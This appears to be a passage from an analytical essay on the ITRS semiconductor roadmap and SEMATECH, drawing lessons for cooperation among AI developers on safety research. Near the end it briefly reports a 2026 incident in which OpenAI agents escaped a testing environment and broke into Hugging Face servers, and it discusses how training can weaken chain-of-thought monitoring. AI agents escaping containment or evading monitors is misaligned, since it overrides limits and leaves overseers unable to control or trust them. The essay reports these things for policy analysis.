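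research share this year = a × (SEMATECH member this year) + b × (research share last year) + company, year and age effects

The company effects remove lasting differences between companies, and the year effects remove anything that affected the whole industry. The number a is then the change in research spending associated with membership. Irwin and Klenow found that it was negative, between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a fall of 1.4 points is about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of all research spending in the sample. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members were mainly sharing research and avoiding duplication.

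If that is right, it supports a version of the first premise, since the companies got the same knowledge for less money. But the study has limits, several of which Irwin and Klenow point out. It only measures how members changed relative to non-members, who may also have benefited. Companies chose whether to join, so those that did may have differed in ways that also affected their budgets. The results for productivity, the measure closest to the pace of progress, were too imprecise to support a conclusion. Nearly all the data also come from before 1993, when the first industry roadmap appeared.

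Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, repeated the analysis with data from Irwin and Klenow and found serious problems. The published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets, and one estimate was wrong by a factor of 100. For the full period, the corrected figures are a fall of 1.5 points when larger companies get more weight and practically no change when all companies count equally. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make or design chips or similar components. Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but this only made the estimates less certain. They think SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, and that one can conclude little from this about what the consortium achieved.

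They also question whether sharing necessarily reduces spending. Suppose two companies each have a project that would bring in $110 million but needs the same $60 million of groundwork, plus $60 million of the company's own development. Neither will start, because each would lose $10 million. If they split the groundwork, each spends $90 million and makes a profit of $20 million. Sharing has then raised total research spending from nothing to $180 million. So a study of budgets cannot settle whether rivals' research achieved more overall.

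The best evidence of SEMATECH's value may be that most of its members stayed after the federal subsidy ended in 1996 and paid more than before. They evidently thought membership was worth the money, but the benefit could have been better equipment, information about competitors or influence over suppliers, none of which would necessarily have made the next node arrive sooner.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

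People often describe Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the 2007 ITRS described its own tables the same way, at least in part. *Which dreams come true?* (Barnett, Starbuck and Pant, 2003) argues that the law has been accurate partly because people expected it to be. A supplier that expects chipmakers to want a new machine in 1998 has it ready by then, so the chipmakers can start production. Moore himself eventually came to see the law as something that "almost drove" the industry rather than just recording its progress, according to *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* in Bits&Chips.

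Others doubt that expectations had much effect on the pace. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* contrasts two views. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Wired, thinks the law comes from the materials themselves, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. Brock compares the law to an act of Congress and says the industry's leading institutions agreed to uphold it because it helped them coordinate. If Kelly is right, a roadmap could forecast progress very well without affecting its pace.

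Moore's law may also seem more accurate than it was because people adjusted it to fit the results. Mollick (2006) finds that its actual performance does not justify the praise it receives. In 1965 Moore predicted a doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The industry later used 18 months, a figure that came from the memory makers' schedule.

The roadmap's dates are a better test because the editors printed them in advance. If the prophecy had fulfilled itself exactly, nodes would have arrived on schedule, but the 250-nanometre node came early, and by 2001 companies were again shrinking their chips faster than planned. The schedule was not a very good forecast either, since its dates were too late more than once. The more general belief that shrinking would continue and that a company had to be ready for it may have been self-fulfilling. Any such effect had limits,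 since according to Flamm the two-year cycle ended in 2014, when the ITRS was still running, and Intel's next node took about five years.

Better evidence could show whether the roadmap coordinated suppliers or only forecast their progress. Coordination should make the machines, masks and resists for a new node become available closer together, which an accurate forecast alone would not do. A researcher could therefore measure whether the gaps between them narrowed after 1992. Suppliers' internal plans would also help. If suppliers waited until the ITRS committee moved a date before rescheduling projects that had been going well, they were following the roadmap. If they had already changed their plans, the committee was updating the roadmap to match.

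Neither Flamm nor Irwin and Klenow ran tests like these. The roadmap probably helped somewhat, because the problem it addressed was real and the companies kept paying people to work on it. But the evidence does not show that it caused the move to a two-year cycle, and the faster cycle explains only a small part of the fall in prices.

### Why calls to slow down failed

Research and new factories were so expensive that people in the industry repeatedly asked for a slower cycle, to give companies more time to earn back the cost of each node. The roadmaps of the 2000s kept the two-year interval for the near future and showed a return to a three-year interval after that. When Flamm wrote in 2009, the calls for a slower cycle had mostly gone unanswered.

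Flamm's explanation is that a company gains no advantage over its rivals by slowing down if they slow down too, and may lose a great deal if they don't. As long as there was a decent chance that a rival would keep to the two-year cycle and bring out better chips first, it was safer to keep going. Companies could therefore have kept up the pace even if a slower one would have been more profitable for the industry as a whole.

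Getting ten suppliers ready for the same date is a coordination problem. The suppliers want to match each other, so a table of dates may be all they need. Slowing down, by contrast, is a collective-action dilemma, because any chipmaker that ignores the slower schedule could win customers from those that follow it. The roadmap had no way to stop that, so it could speed up a race more easily than slow one down. This is a concern for any shared schedule among AI developers.

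Some chipmakers eventually slowed down, when a new node stopped being worth the money. Nvidia and AMD, which compete in graphics chips and pay other companies to manufacture them, both skipped the 20-nanometre generation. They launched 28-nanometre graphics chips in 2011 and did not move to a new node until 2016. Both had complained publicly that manufacturing costs were no longer falling as they used to, so each had less reason to fear that the other would move first.

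## Why the roadmap ended in 2016

The Semiconductor Industry Association announced the end of the ITRS in July 2016, when it released the last edition. In a statement quoted by HPCwire, it blamed "ever-evolving research needs and technology challenges" and said that industry leaders would look for other ways to advance research. This does not explain much, because the industry had faced changing needs and hard problems for as long as the roadmap had existed, and had used the roadmap to list them. The Association was franker with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, citing waning participation by companies and an interest in other initiatives, according to the magazine's report, which Climateer Investing's *Moore's Law* (2016) reposted.

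The sponsors left over several years. Khan's doctoral thesis on the industry's research institutions, *Scaling Moore's Wall* (2017), reports that SRC and SEMATECH last supported the 2013 edition. SEMATECH stopped operating as a separate organisation in 2015, after its largest members pulled out. Finally, the Association told contributors that it would not fund any more roadmaps, according to Singer's Semiconductor Digest editorial, *New roadmap, new strategy*.

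The roadmap probably ended because the companies no longer thought it was worth their engineers' time or the information they had to share with each other to write it. Money can hardly have been the main obstacle. The American process cost about $1 million a year in the 1990s, and even if the international one cost several times as much, that was very little for companies whose factories cost billions.

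### More than one direction

The last edition predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021, with gates about 10 nanometres long. The previous edition, published in 2014, had expected gates to keep shrinking until at least 2028, according to Fudzilla's *Transistors will stop shrinking in five years* (2016). Chipmakers could still make shorter gates, as SemiWiki pointed out, but the expense would be hard to justify. Standing transistors upright and stacking them in layers would be a cheaper way to fit more on a chip. Memory makers were already doing this, and Samsung had just announced a chip with 48 layers.

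But the roadmap had survived a similar shock before. Until the early 2000s, engineers could lower a transistor's voltage as they shrank it, so smaller transistors ran faster without making the chip hotter. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005. Khan notes that the 2003 ITRS projected that processor clock speeds would rise from about 3 gigahertz in 2003 to 53 gigahertz in 2018. They levelled off at a few gigahertz instead, and companies began to put several processors on each chip. This forecast was one of the roadmap's most important and was wrong by a factor of more than ten, but the sponsors kept the roadmap going for another decade.

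Difficult physics had brought five regions together to plan in 1998. The industry could see by then that the insulating layer in its transistors would soon be too thin to work. *Roadmapping of Nanoelectronics for the New Electronics Industry* (Gargini, Balestra and Hayashi, 2021) credits the ITRS with organising the worldwide effort to redesign the transistor, with new materials and a channel shaped like a fin. It says the changes reached mass production by 2011, in less than half the 25 years or so that a major change in transistors had usually taken. Paolo Gargini chaired the roadmap, so he has a reputation at stake in this account. Still, since difficult physics had been a reason to plan together, it is hard to argue that it made the industry give up planning in 2016. The last edition of the roadmap did not treat progress as over either, and criticised the press for confusing the end of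 one way of improving chips with the end of Moore's law.

Research had spread in more directions, which the later editions sorted into three groups. "More Moore" meant further improvement of the standard transistor, which engineers call CMOS. "More than Moore" meant adding other functions to chips, such as sensors and radio parts. "Beyond CMOS" meant finding a replacement for the transistor. Only the first resembled the work the roadmap had coordinated in the 1990s. A better lithography machine had helped almost every chipmaker, but a new medical sensor helps mainly the companies that sell them, and they may need their own processes and materials. Khan observes that such work has no common research platform.

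The roadmap's editors could say what the industry needed from a new transistor, but nobody knew how to get there, so they could not divide the work among suppliers and set a date for each part. From 2001 the ITRS had a chapter on experimental devices. It listed more than 20 candidate logic technologies over the years, and the editors added and removed entries as research succeeded or stalled. By Khan's tally, none of the five candidates from 2001 was still on the list a decade later. In 2003, researchers at SRC calculated that even a completely new kind of electronic switch might not get much smaller or faster than the best possible CMOS, because both would face the same limit on removing heat. The editors concluded that year that none of the candidates was viable.

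### From 19 companies to four

The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* reported in 2016 that a factory for the most advanced processors cost around $7 billion. Handel Jones, a consultant, expected the cost to pass $16 billion at the 5-nanometre node, nearly a third of Intel's yearly revenue. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, now puts the cost of a factory at $10 billion to $20 billion, and the price of a lithography machine of the newest type at more than $400 million.

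Most chipmakers could not keep up. IEEE Spectrum counted 19 companies making logic chips, such as processors, with the most advanced transistors in 2001, when the 130-nanometre node was coming into use. By 2016, at 14 or 16 nanometres, there were four: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018, which left three. A broader count by the market research firm VLSI Research, which presumably included memory makers, found 29 companies with their own leading-edge factories in 2001 and eight in 2015.

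Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at that firm, told IEEE Spectrum that American chipmakers had cooperated for two reasons. In the early 1990s suppliers had a hard time finding out what the chipmakers needed, and research money was limited, so it made sense for the chipmakers to set priorities together. Both reasons weakened as companies dropped out. For 20 suppliers to meet separately with 19 chipmakers would take 380 sets of talks, but with four chipmakers it takes only 80, and the suppliers already know whom to call. According to Fudzilla, the remaining four could talk directly to their suppliers and did not want to tell their rivals what they were doing. HEXUS adds that each had its own roadmap by then.

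The same thing was happening to joint research. In the early 2000s several consortia had worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most important new way of printing chips. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC each bought a stake in ASML, the leading maker of the machines, and concentrated their efforts there. A consortium that was preparing for larger silicon wafers stalled after Intel and Samsung left. SRC and IMEC, a Belgian research centre, began letting members earmark their contributions for projects they chose. Khan describes this as turning part of a collaborative organisation into a private contractor.

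These changes also weakened companies' reasons to contribute to the roadmap. In the 1990s, a company that helped solve a shared problem could expect others to solve some of its problems in return. IBM spent decades on copper wiring for chips, and within a few years of its success, many companies that had never researched copper were using it. With only four companies still making the most advanced chips, there are few others to contribute, and each is a direct competitor. The rest of the industry can wait and buy the results through foundries such as TSMC, which make chips to other companies' designs.

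Consolidation fits the record better than any other single explanation, because it accounts for both the Association's remark about participation and the decline of the other joint bodies. But it was slow. SRC's full membership had been falling since the early 1990s, when the roadmap was new, so a shrinking group can evidently keep a plan going for a long time. Companies left partly because shrinking transistors had become so hard and expensive, so the limits of physics contributed indirectly to the roadmap's end, even though they had not stopped the planning before.

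### Requirements from phone and data-centre companies

Gargini instead attributes the roadmap's end to customers gaining control over which chips were made. During the 1990s, chipmakers brought out faster processors and larger memories so quickly that computer makers barely had time to build them into products. The roadmap could start with the transistor, and the rest of the electronics industry would use whatever chips resulted. In the 2000s, foundries and independent design firms let a phone company order the chip it wanted. Gargini and colleagues write that a faster processor no longer triggers the design of a new computer, whereas the design of a new phone creates demand for new chips.

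Khan gives evidence that some chip customers could do without the newest manufacturing process. Apple began designing its own chips in 2008 and Amazon in 2015, and Google also brought chip design in-house. Google said its machine-learning chip was 100 times better than chips on the market by some measures, although it used older manufacturing technology. The gain came from fitting the design to one kind of calculation. Other customers also managed with older processes, and in late 2016 TSMC still earned about 10 percent of its revenue from processes dating from around 2000.

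The important difference for a roadmap is that a smaller transistor improves nearly everybody's products, while a chip for Google's machine learning software improves Google's. Companies like Google also had little connection with the industry's joint institutions. The largest chip customers of the 1980s, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Honeywell, had been early members of SRC. Their successors had not joined, and Khan found no sign that they wanted to.

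This explains well why the roadmap's contents had to change, but less well why the roadmap ended, because the editors had already rebuilt the last edition around the needs of whole systems. The Association, the chipmakers' trade body, withdrew its money anyway. Gargini, who went on to lead the successor, writes that the ITRS "morphed" into it, but that description leaves out the Association's choice not to join.

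### Node names that no longer measured anything

Down to the 500-nanometre node, the name of each chip generation matched the length of its transistor gates and was close to the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern. In the mid-1990s chipmakers began shrinking gates faster than everything else, because shorter gates sped up processors. Transistors at the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Dataweek quotes.

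Later the error went the other way. When Intel introduced fin-shaped transistors at its 22-nanometre node in 2011, the gates were 26 nanometres long, the half-pitch was 40 nanometres and the fins were 8 nanometres wide. *The Node Is Nonsense* gives these figures and quotes Gargini's view that the node number "had by then absolutely no meaning". By 2020 the gap between the node number and the half-pitch was much larger. According to EDACafe (2020), that year's edition of the ITRS's successor stated that the generation companies sold as 5-nanometre was an 18-nanometre node by the proper definition. A grid of lines with a true 5-nanometre half-pitch would have about 13 times as many crossings in the same area as an 18-nanometre one.

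The names also came to mean different things at different companies, so a customer could not assume that two processes with the same number were equally dense. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* describes one attempt to replace the names. Philip Wong of Stanford, who took part, thought the old names did harm because, as the numbers approached zero, other researchers got the impression that nothing was left to improve.

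The drift of process names away from actual dimensions probably did little to end the roadmap. It had started 20 years before the last edition, and engineers could still look up the dimensions in the requirements tables, which listed gate length and half-pitch in separate rows. The drift looks more like a result of the same changes that ended the roadmap. While companies were all working towards the same dimensions in the same year, a name was a convenient label for the shared target. Once each company had its own schedule, it could use the name to sell its process, and it had good reason to choose a small number.

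### The roadmaps that followed

The editors started to reorganise the ITRS in 2012. In 2015 they replaced its 17 working groups with seven focus teams and renamed it ITRS 2.0. The new teams covered subjects such as system integration and connectivity instead of stages of manufacturing, and lithography no longer had its own team. The contributors now started from what a data centre or a phone would need and worked back to the transistor.

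The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) inherited this approach and much of the staff. It restored lithography and metrology as separate subjects and added new ones, including quantum computing, reaching 13 teams by 2021. It also kept the 15-year horizon and the schedule of major revisions every two years with smaller ones in between. Chipmakers' trade associations in five regions had backed the ITRS, but the IRDS committee represents two IEEE societies, a European academic association and a Japanese roadmapping group.

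Another group split off to work on heterogeneous integration, the combining of separately made components, such as processors, memory and sensors, in a single package. The group's committee met in San Francisco in July 2016, the month the last ITRS appeared, according to the trade site 3D InCites. Bill Chen of ASE, a packaging company, chaired the committee, and SEMI, the suppliers' trade association, was a sponsor.

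| Roadmap | Began or appeared | Who backs or wrote it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRS 2.0 | Seven teams from 2015, published 2016 | The chip industry associations | Chips, starting from the needs of whole systems |
| International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) | 2016 | IEEE, with European and Japanese partners | Computing from the transistor to the data centre |
| Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap | 2016 | Two IEEE societies and SEMI | Combining different components in one package |
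| Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) Roadmap | 2023 | Hundreds of experts from companies, universities and government | Goals for the industry over 5, 10 and 20 years |

The leading chipmakers, or at least the association that spoke for them, had lost interest in the ITRS by the time it ended. Many of the volunteer engineers wanted to continue, and within months they found new sponsors, mostly professional societies and suppliers. This is evidence that there was still planning to do.

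### Whether the gap did any harm

*New Roadmap for Microelectronics*, the paper that presents the MAPT roadmap, says that the ITRS had kept technology development "efficient and aligned" and that years of disjointed effort followed its end. The industry no longer had a single plan, and besides the roadmaps in the table, the Semiconductor Industry Association and SRC drew up their own research priorities. But Tom Salmon of SEMI told 3D InCites in 2016 that there were "tons of different roadmaps" and always had been, so the contrast with the ITRS years may be less sharp than the paper suggests.

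The last ITRS, as reproduced in *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018), scheduled the "6/5" nanometre node for 2021 and the "4/3" node for 2024. Chips that their makers called 5-nanometre were on sale in 2020, and Samsung and TSMC both started producing 3-nanometre chips in 2022. By this rough test, the leading companies were a year or two ahead of the plan after they had stopped writing it. But the node names no longer corresponded to any measurement, so a company could partly meet such a schedule by choosing the right name.

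A change in the transistor's structure is harder to relabel. The last ITRS forecast that chipmakers would replace the fin-shaped transistor around 2019 with one whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides. Samsung first produced such transistors in 2022, in its 3-nanometre process, and TSMC kept fins for that generation. By this measure the industry was at least three years late. A shared roadmap might have brought the new structure sooner, but it is just as possible that fins worked well enough for longer than forecast.

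Two of the clearest failures of coordination happened while the ITRS was still running. Extreme ultraviolet lithography was about a decade late, and Intel's two-year cycle ended before the roadmap's last edition came out. While factories waited for the new lithography, they had to print some layers two or four times with older machines, which raised their costs. From 2013, several companies reported that each transistor was becoming more expensive at the newest nodes. The roadmap had listed the lithography problem for years, but ASML and its three big customers eventually solved it through a private arrangement.

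The search for a new transistor was also short of money long before 2016, although the ITRS had warned since 2001 that the industry would need one and had identified this as the biggest gap in the industry's research. The main American programme, the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, began in 2005 and averaged about $20 million a year from public and private sources combined, a tenth of SEMATECH's old budget. A related programme later spent about $50 million a year on six research centres, but only three of them worked on replacements for CMOS. Khan blames the structure of the industry, in which the companies most likely to use the results were few and under financial pressure, and their customers did not take part.

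So the leading edge of chipmaking provides little support for the paper's complaint, which is more plausible for everyone else. TSMC's suppliers can ask TSMC what it will need in five years, but university laboratories and small makers of measuring instruments usually cannot, and they were the readers who had depended on a public document. Any harm to them would show up as duplicated projects and instruments that arrived too early or too late, but nobody seems to have measured it.

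### A field with few leaders and no agreed path

Alignment research today looks more like the chip industry of 2016 than that of 1992. Five of the six companies that signed the White House Accord train frontier models, which is close to the number of chipmakers left at the leading edge in 2016. The five disagree on how to solve alignment. If the chip industry is a guide, the frontier developers will see little need for a public plan, because so few companies can settle matters in private meetings. A roadmap might well still appear, but academics and professional societies would write most of it, with limited knowledge of what the developers are working on.

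An alignment roadmap would probably resemble the ITRS chapter on experimental devices more than the one on lithography. It could describe the candidate methods, say how mature each one is and drop those that fail. It could not set a 2029 deadline for a research group to deliver a certain part of the solution, because no one would know what the parts are. Even comparing the candidates might be slow. Researchers published the first standard benchmarks for new transistors around 2010, nine years after the chapter first appeared, and many of the devices still had no working prototype.

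The chip industry also gives some reason to expect better. Hutcheson's original reason for the roadmap, that suppliers could not find out what chipmakers needed, may apply quite well to alignment. Many safety researchers work at universities and non-profit organisations and cannot see developers' unreleased models or the problems that come up in training them. A document describing both would be useful even without dates. But chipmakers had to buy from their suppliers, so they lost money when a supplier guessed wrong. A frontier developer loses much less by ignoring outside safety researchers, at least in the short run.

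A few rivals can also cooperate without a roadmap when they all need the same thing. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in one lithography company because none of them could build the machine alone and none could progress without it. Frontier developers might likewise pay for a shared safety tool or laboratory, if there is one they all need as much.

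## Which safety research competing developers could share

Frontier developers that all need the same safety tool may still refuse to build it together if that means showing rivals how they train their models. SEMATECH's members had a similar problem with their manufacturing secrets, and they didn't settle on work they were willing to share until the consortium's second year.

### What makes research pre-competitive

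Research is pre-competitive when no rival expects to win customers by keeping it private. It doesn't have to be early or basic. About 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

Very little would pass this test if companies applied it strictly, since almost any knowledge is worth something to its owner. In practice a company can compare what it would save by sharing with the extra profit it expects from having the result alone. If N companies each need the same work, which costs C, and they split the bill evenly, each saves:

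C × (1 − 1/N)

Five developers that split the cost of a $10 million project equally would each pay $2 million, saving $8 million compared with funding it alone. Each should agree to share if keeping the result from the others is worth less than $8 million to it.

Rising costs can therefore turn competitive research into pre-competitive research. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier move to larger silicon wafers, and both concluded that being first was not worth the expense. Developing the machines for 200-millimetre wafers had cost about $1 billion. Developing those for 300-millimetre wafers was likely to cost more than $10 billion, and more than 20 chipmakers shared the work through two consortia, as Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998) describe in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*.

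Sharing pre-competitive research reaches fewer people than publishing it openly, which gives the results to everyone, including people who paid nothing and people who mean harm. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, SEMATECH's members could buy the equipment it funded six to nine months earlier than other companies could.

Companies can also agree on a standard without doing any research together. Chipmakers had used ten kinds of carrier to move 200-millimetre wafers around their factories. For larger wafers, the two consortia told suppliers they would accept only two kinds.

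An agreement on products settles what companies sell, when, or at what price. SEMATECH's charter kept it out of such agreements by barring it from making chips for sale. Its only product was to be "generic technology", which the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) defined as knowledge about how to make chips rather than about specific designs. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) includes agreed pauses in development, joint testing and the exchange of incident reports among the ways AI companies could cooperate. But a pause is an agreement on products, even when its purpose is safety, and it faces much more legal scrutiny than shared research.

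### Where the chipmakers drew the line

SEMATECH's founders planned to share more than they did. The consortium was going to run two production lines, using memory-chip processes from IBM and AT&T. In a talk printed in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Gordon Moore recalled that some members expected this to give them the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing.

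The members were also reluctant to show each other their process recipes, the settings and sequence of the hundred or more steps that turn a wafer into chips. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that members were spending far more on their own processes than SEMATECH was, and would not lend it their best engineers. So SEMATECH moved its money to projects with the suppliers of machines and materials. Members could safely pool their tests of a new machine because each would use it with its own recipe and chip designs.

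The suppliers were rivals too, so a company that brought a prototype to SEMATECH's laboratory risked showing it to competitors. Most of the work therefore moved to the suppliers' own sites, and suppliers generally kept the patents. Selete, the Japanese consortium for the larger wafers, tested machines in a central laboratory and had to put up temporary barriers between similar machines.

In 2004 SEMATECH also divided its own members by spinning off some of its manufacturing projects into the International Semiconductor Manufacturing Initiative, which companies could join separately. The nine full members, including rivals such as Intel, IBM and Samsung, belonged to both. According to Flamm, companies that joined only the Initiative, such as TSMC, NEC and Panasonic, had no access to the most advanced research, including lithography, which the full members shared with each other. This restriction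 may have protected the membership fee as much as any secret, because few companies would pay for full membership if the lower tier came with the same research. It evidently did TSMC no lasting harm, since TSMC was still at the leading edge in 2016.

Semiconductor companies tended to find they could share more than they had thought. William Spencer remembered an engineer whose employer had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet", according to the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*. But members soon discovered they had been working separately on the same problems. Herbert Bennett of NIST wrote in *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* (2000) that people who work on roadmaps often realise they could share more than half of what they know, though he was arguing for another roadmap and gave no count to support the figure. AI developers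 may likewise be overestimating how much of their safety work is secret, but they would have to talk to each other to find out.

### Three questions for safety research

AI developers need a stricter test for sharing safety research than chipmakers needed for sharing theirs. Besides asking whether a result wins customers, a developer has to ask whether sharing it would reveal how to build more capable models or help someone cause harm.

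Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, apply similar criteria to states such as the United States and China. They ask whether joint work could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or let a partner commit sabotage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that work on shared protocols and on mechanisms for verifying each other's claims about AI systems may suit rivals particularly well. Companies in the same country have less reason than states to fear sabotage, but more reason to worry about helping a rival, because they compete for the same customers.

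The table gives rough answers for five kinds of research.

| Research | Wins customers | Reveals capability secrets | Helps attackers | What developers could share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hardly | Yes, if run on unreleased models | Yes, for some test questions | Methods openly, dangerous questions in a closed group |
| Interpretability tools | Hardly, so far | Only when applied to a private model | Rarely | The tools, but not the models |
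| Training methods that improve the product | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Known failures more easily than full methods |
| Safeguards against misuse | Somewhat | Hardly | Yes | Details in a closed group |
| Incident data | No, but disclosure can lose them | Sometimes | Until someone fixes the flaw | Causes and fixes, with private details removed |

### Tests and the 2025 joint evaluation

A test for dangerous abilities might measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer is unlikely to win many customers by having a better test than its rivals. However, a good set of questions may contain information that governments want to keep secret. Developers could publish how they run and score such a test while sharing the questions only within a small group.

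They would also have to run it the same way. The two wafer consortia had trouble exchanging results partly because they tested machines differently. The American one checked single steps, often at the supplier's site, while Selete ran short sequences of steps with a complete recipe, which took up to nine months. AI developers could have the same trouble if, say, one gives its model more time or better tools than another.

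In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both companies first relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved at least as well overall as its own, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

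A company had thus published unflattering findings about itself next to a rival's better results, which is more than most chipmakers ever did. But the models were already on the market, so neither company had to reveal much that was secret. Unreleased models need a second opinion most, because a developer can still change its plans for them. Felstead suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. Commercial secrecy would explain it just as well, since sharing an unreleased model shows a rival what is coming. Each company also knew its own models much better than the other's, which makes the comparisons rough.

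Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, quoted in Silicon Semiconductor, described three stages of cooperation between rivals. They first find facts together, then develop things they all want, and finally use what they have learned to improve current production. Goodall said many collaborations stop after the fact-finding. The joint evaluation belongs to the fact-finding stage.

### Interpretability tools and training methods

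AI companies already share a good deal of safety research by publishing it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and put each one in a single category:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
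| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety tests | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Interpretability researchers try to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people can understand. Delaney and colleagues consider this work relatively unproblematic to publish. Interpretability tools are also the nearest thing in AI to the chipmakers' shared machines. Just as a chipmaker could help improve a machine and then run its secret recipe on it, a developer could help improve an interpretability tool and then apply it to a model that nobody else may see. The tool's builders would still need some models to test it on, but much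 of this work does not require the largest ones.

Training methods are closer to the recipes. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. A developer that shares an improvement to such a method may help its rivals build a better product.

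Yet human feedback is the largest category in the survey. The companies had more reason to do research that improved their products, and probably also more reason to keep some of it private. A count of papers cannot separate these two effects because it leaves out unpublished work, so it does not show that the companies shared commercially valuable research generously. They may also have left some research unpublished for practical reasons, such as the effort of writing a paper.

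The bottom of the table is more useful for planning. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to do more work on deliberately misaligned models, safety by design, or the safety of interacting AI systems. Nobody expects to win customers with this research, so it easily passes the commercial part of the test, but nobody is in a hurry to pay for it either. The counts are more than two years old and the companies' priorities have changed since, but the gap in these areas was real. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

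Developers may find it easier to share what went wrong with a method than the method itself. Moore credited SEMATECH with reducing the number of blind alleys that its members explored separately. AI developers could do the same for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of bad intentions. This only works if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and some kinds of training can make it less faithful. Researchers from several organisations have written a joint position paper on how to preserve this kind of monitoring. If one developer learned that a change in training had made its models harder to monitor and told the others, they could avoid the same mistake.

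But a warning like this can also reveal information a developer wants to keep from rivals. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, helped look for the cause of a drop in monitorability in the company's Astra models. A full explanation would probably tell rivals a lot about how OpenAI trains them. A short explanation, such as "do not reward the model for how its reasoning looks", might be nearly as useful and reveal much less.

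### Safeguards that attackers could study

Filters that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks are easier to defeat for someone who knows how they work. Most developers face much the same attackers, and a trick that gets past one company's filter may well get past another's. Developers therefore have good reason to share such tricks only with each other.

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides clearly gained from preventing an accident, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. AI developers could similarly look for safeguards that they can detach from the model. A filter that checks requests before they reach the model would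 be a better candidate for sharing than a change to how the model learns.

Every additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. If five companies each have a 5 percent chance of leaking a document, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 23 percent. For the most sensitive details, it may be safer to share only the fix, or to let one trusted body test every company's filters and report the weaknesses to each company privately. Chipmakers did not face this problem with their roadmap, because a reader who learned that lithographers needed smoother lines could do little damage with that information.

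### Incident data and the OpenAI dismissals

Incident data should be the easiest kind to share, because a company doesn't build a better product by being the only one that knows why its agents broke into someone's servers. However, a company that reports an accident may lose customers or face a lawsuit, so it has a commercial reason to stay silent even when the information itself has no commercial value. The benefit of reporting also goes mostly to others, since the reporting company already knows what happened.

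OpenAI voluntarily brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the Hugging Face break-in. METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. But Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had violated company rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. They then published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement, as Forlini (2026) reported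 in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

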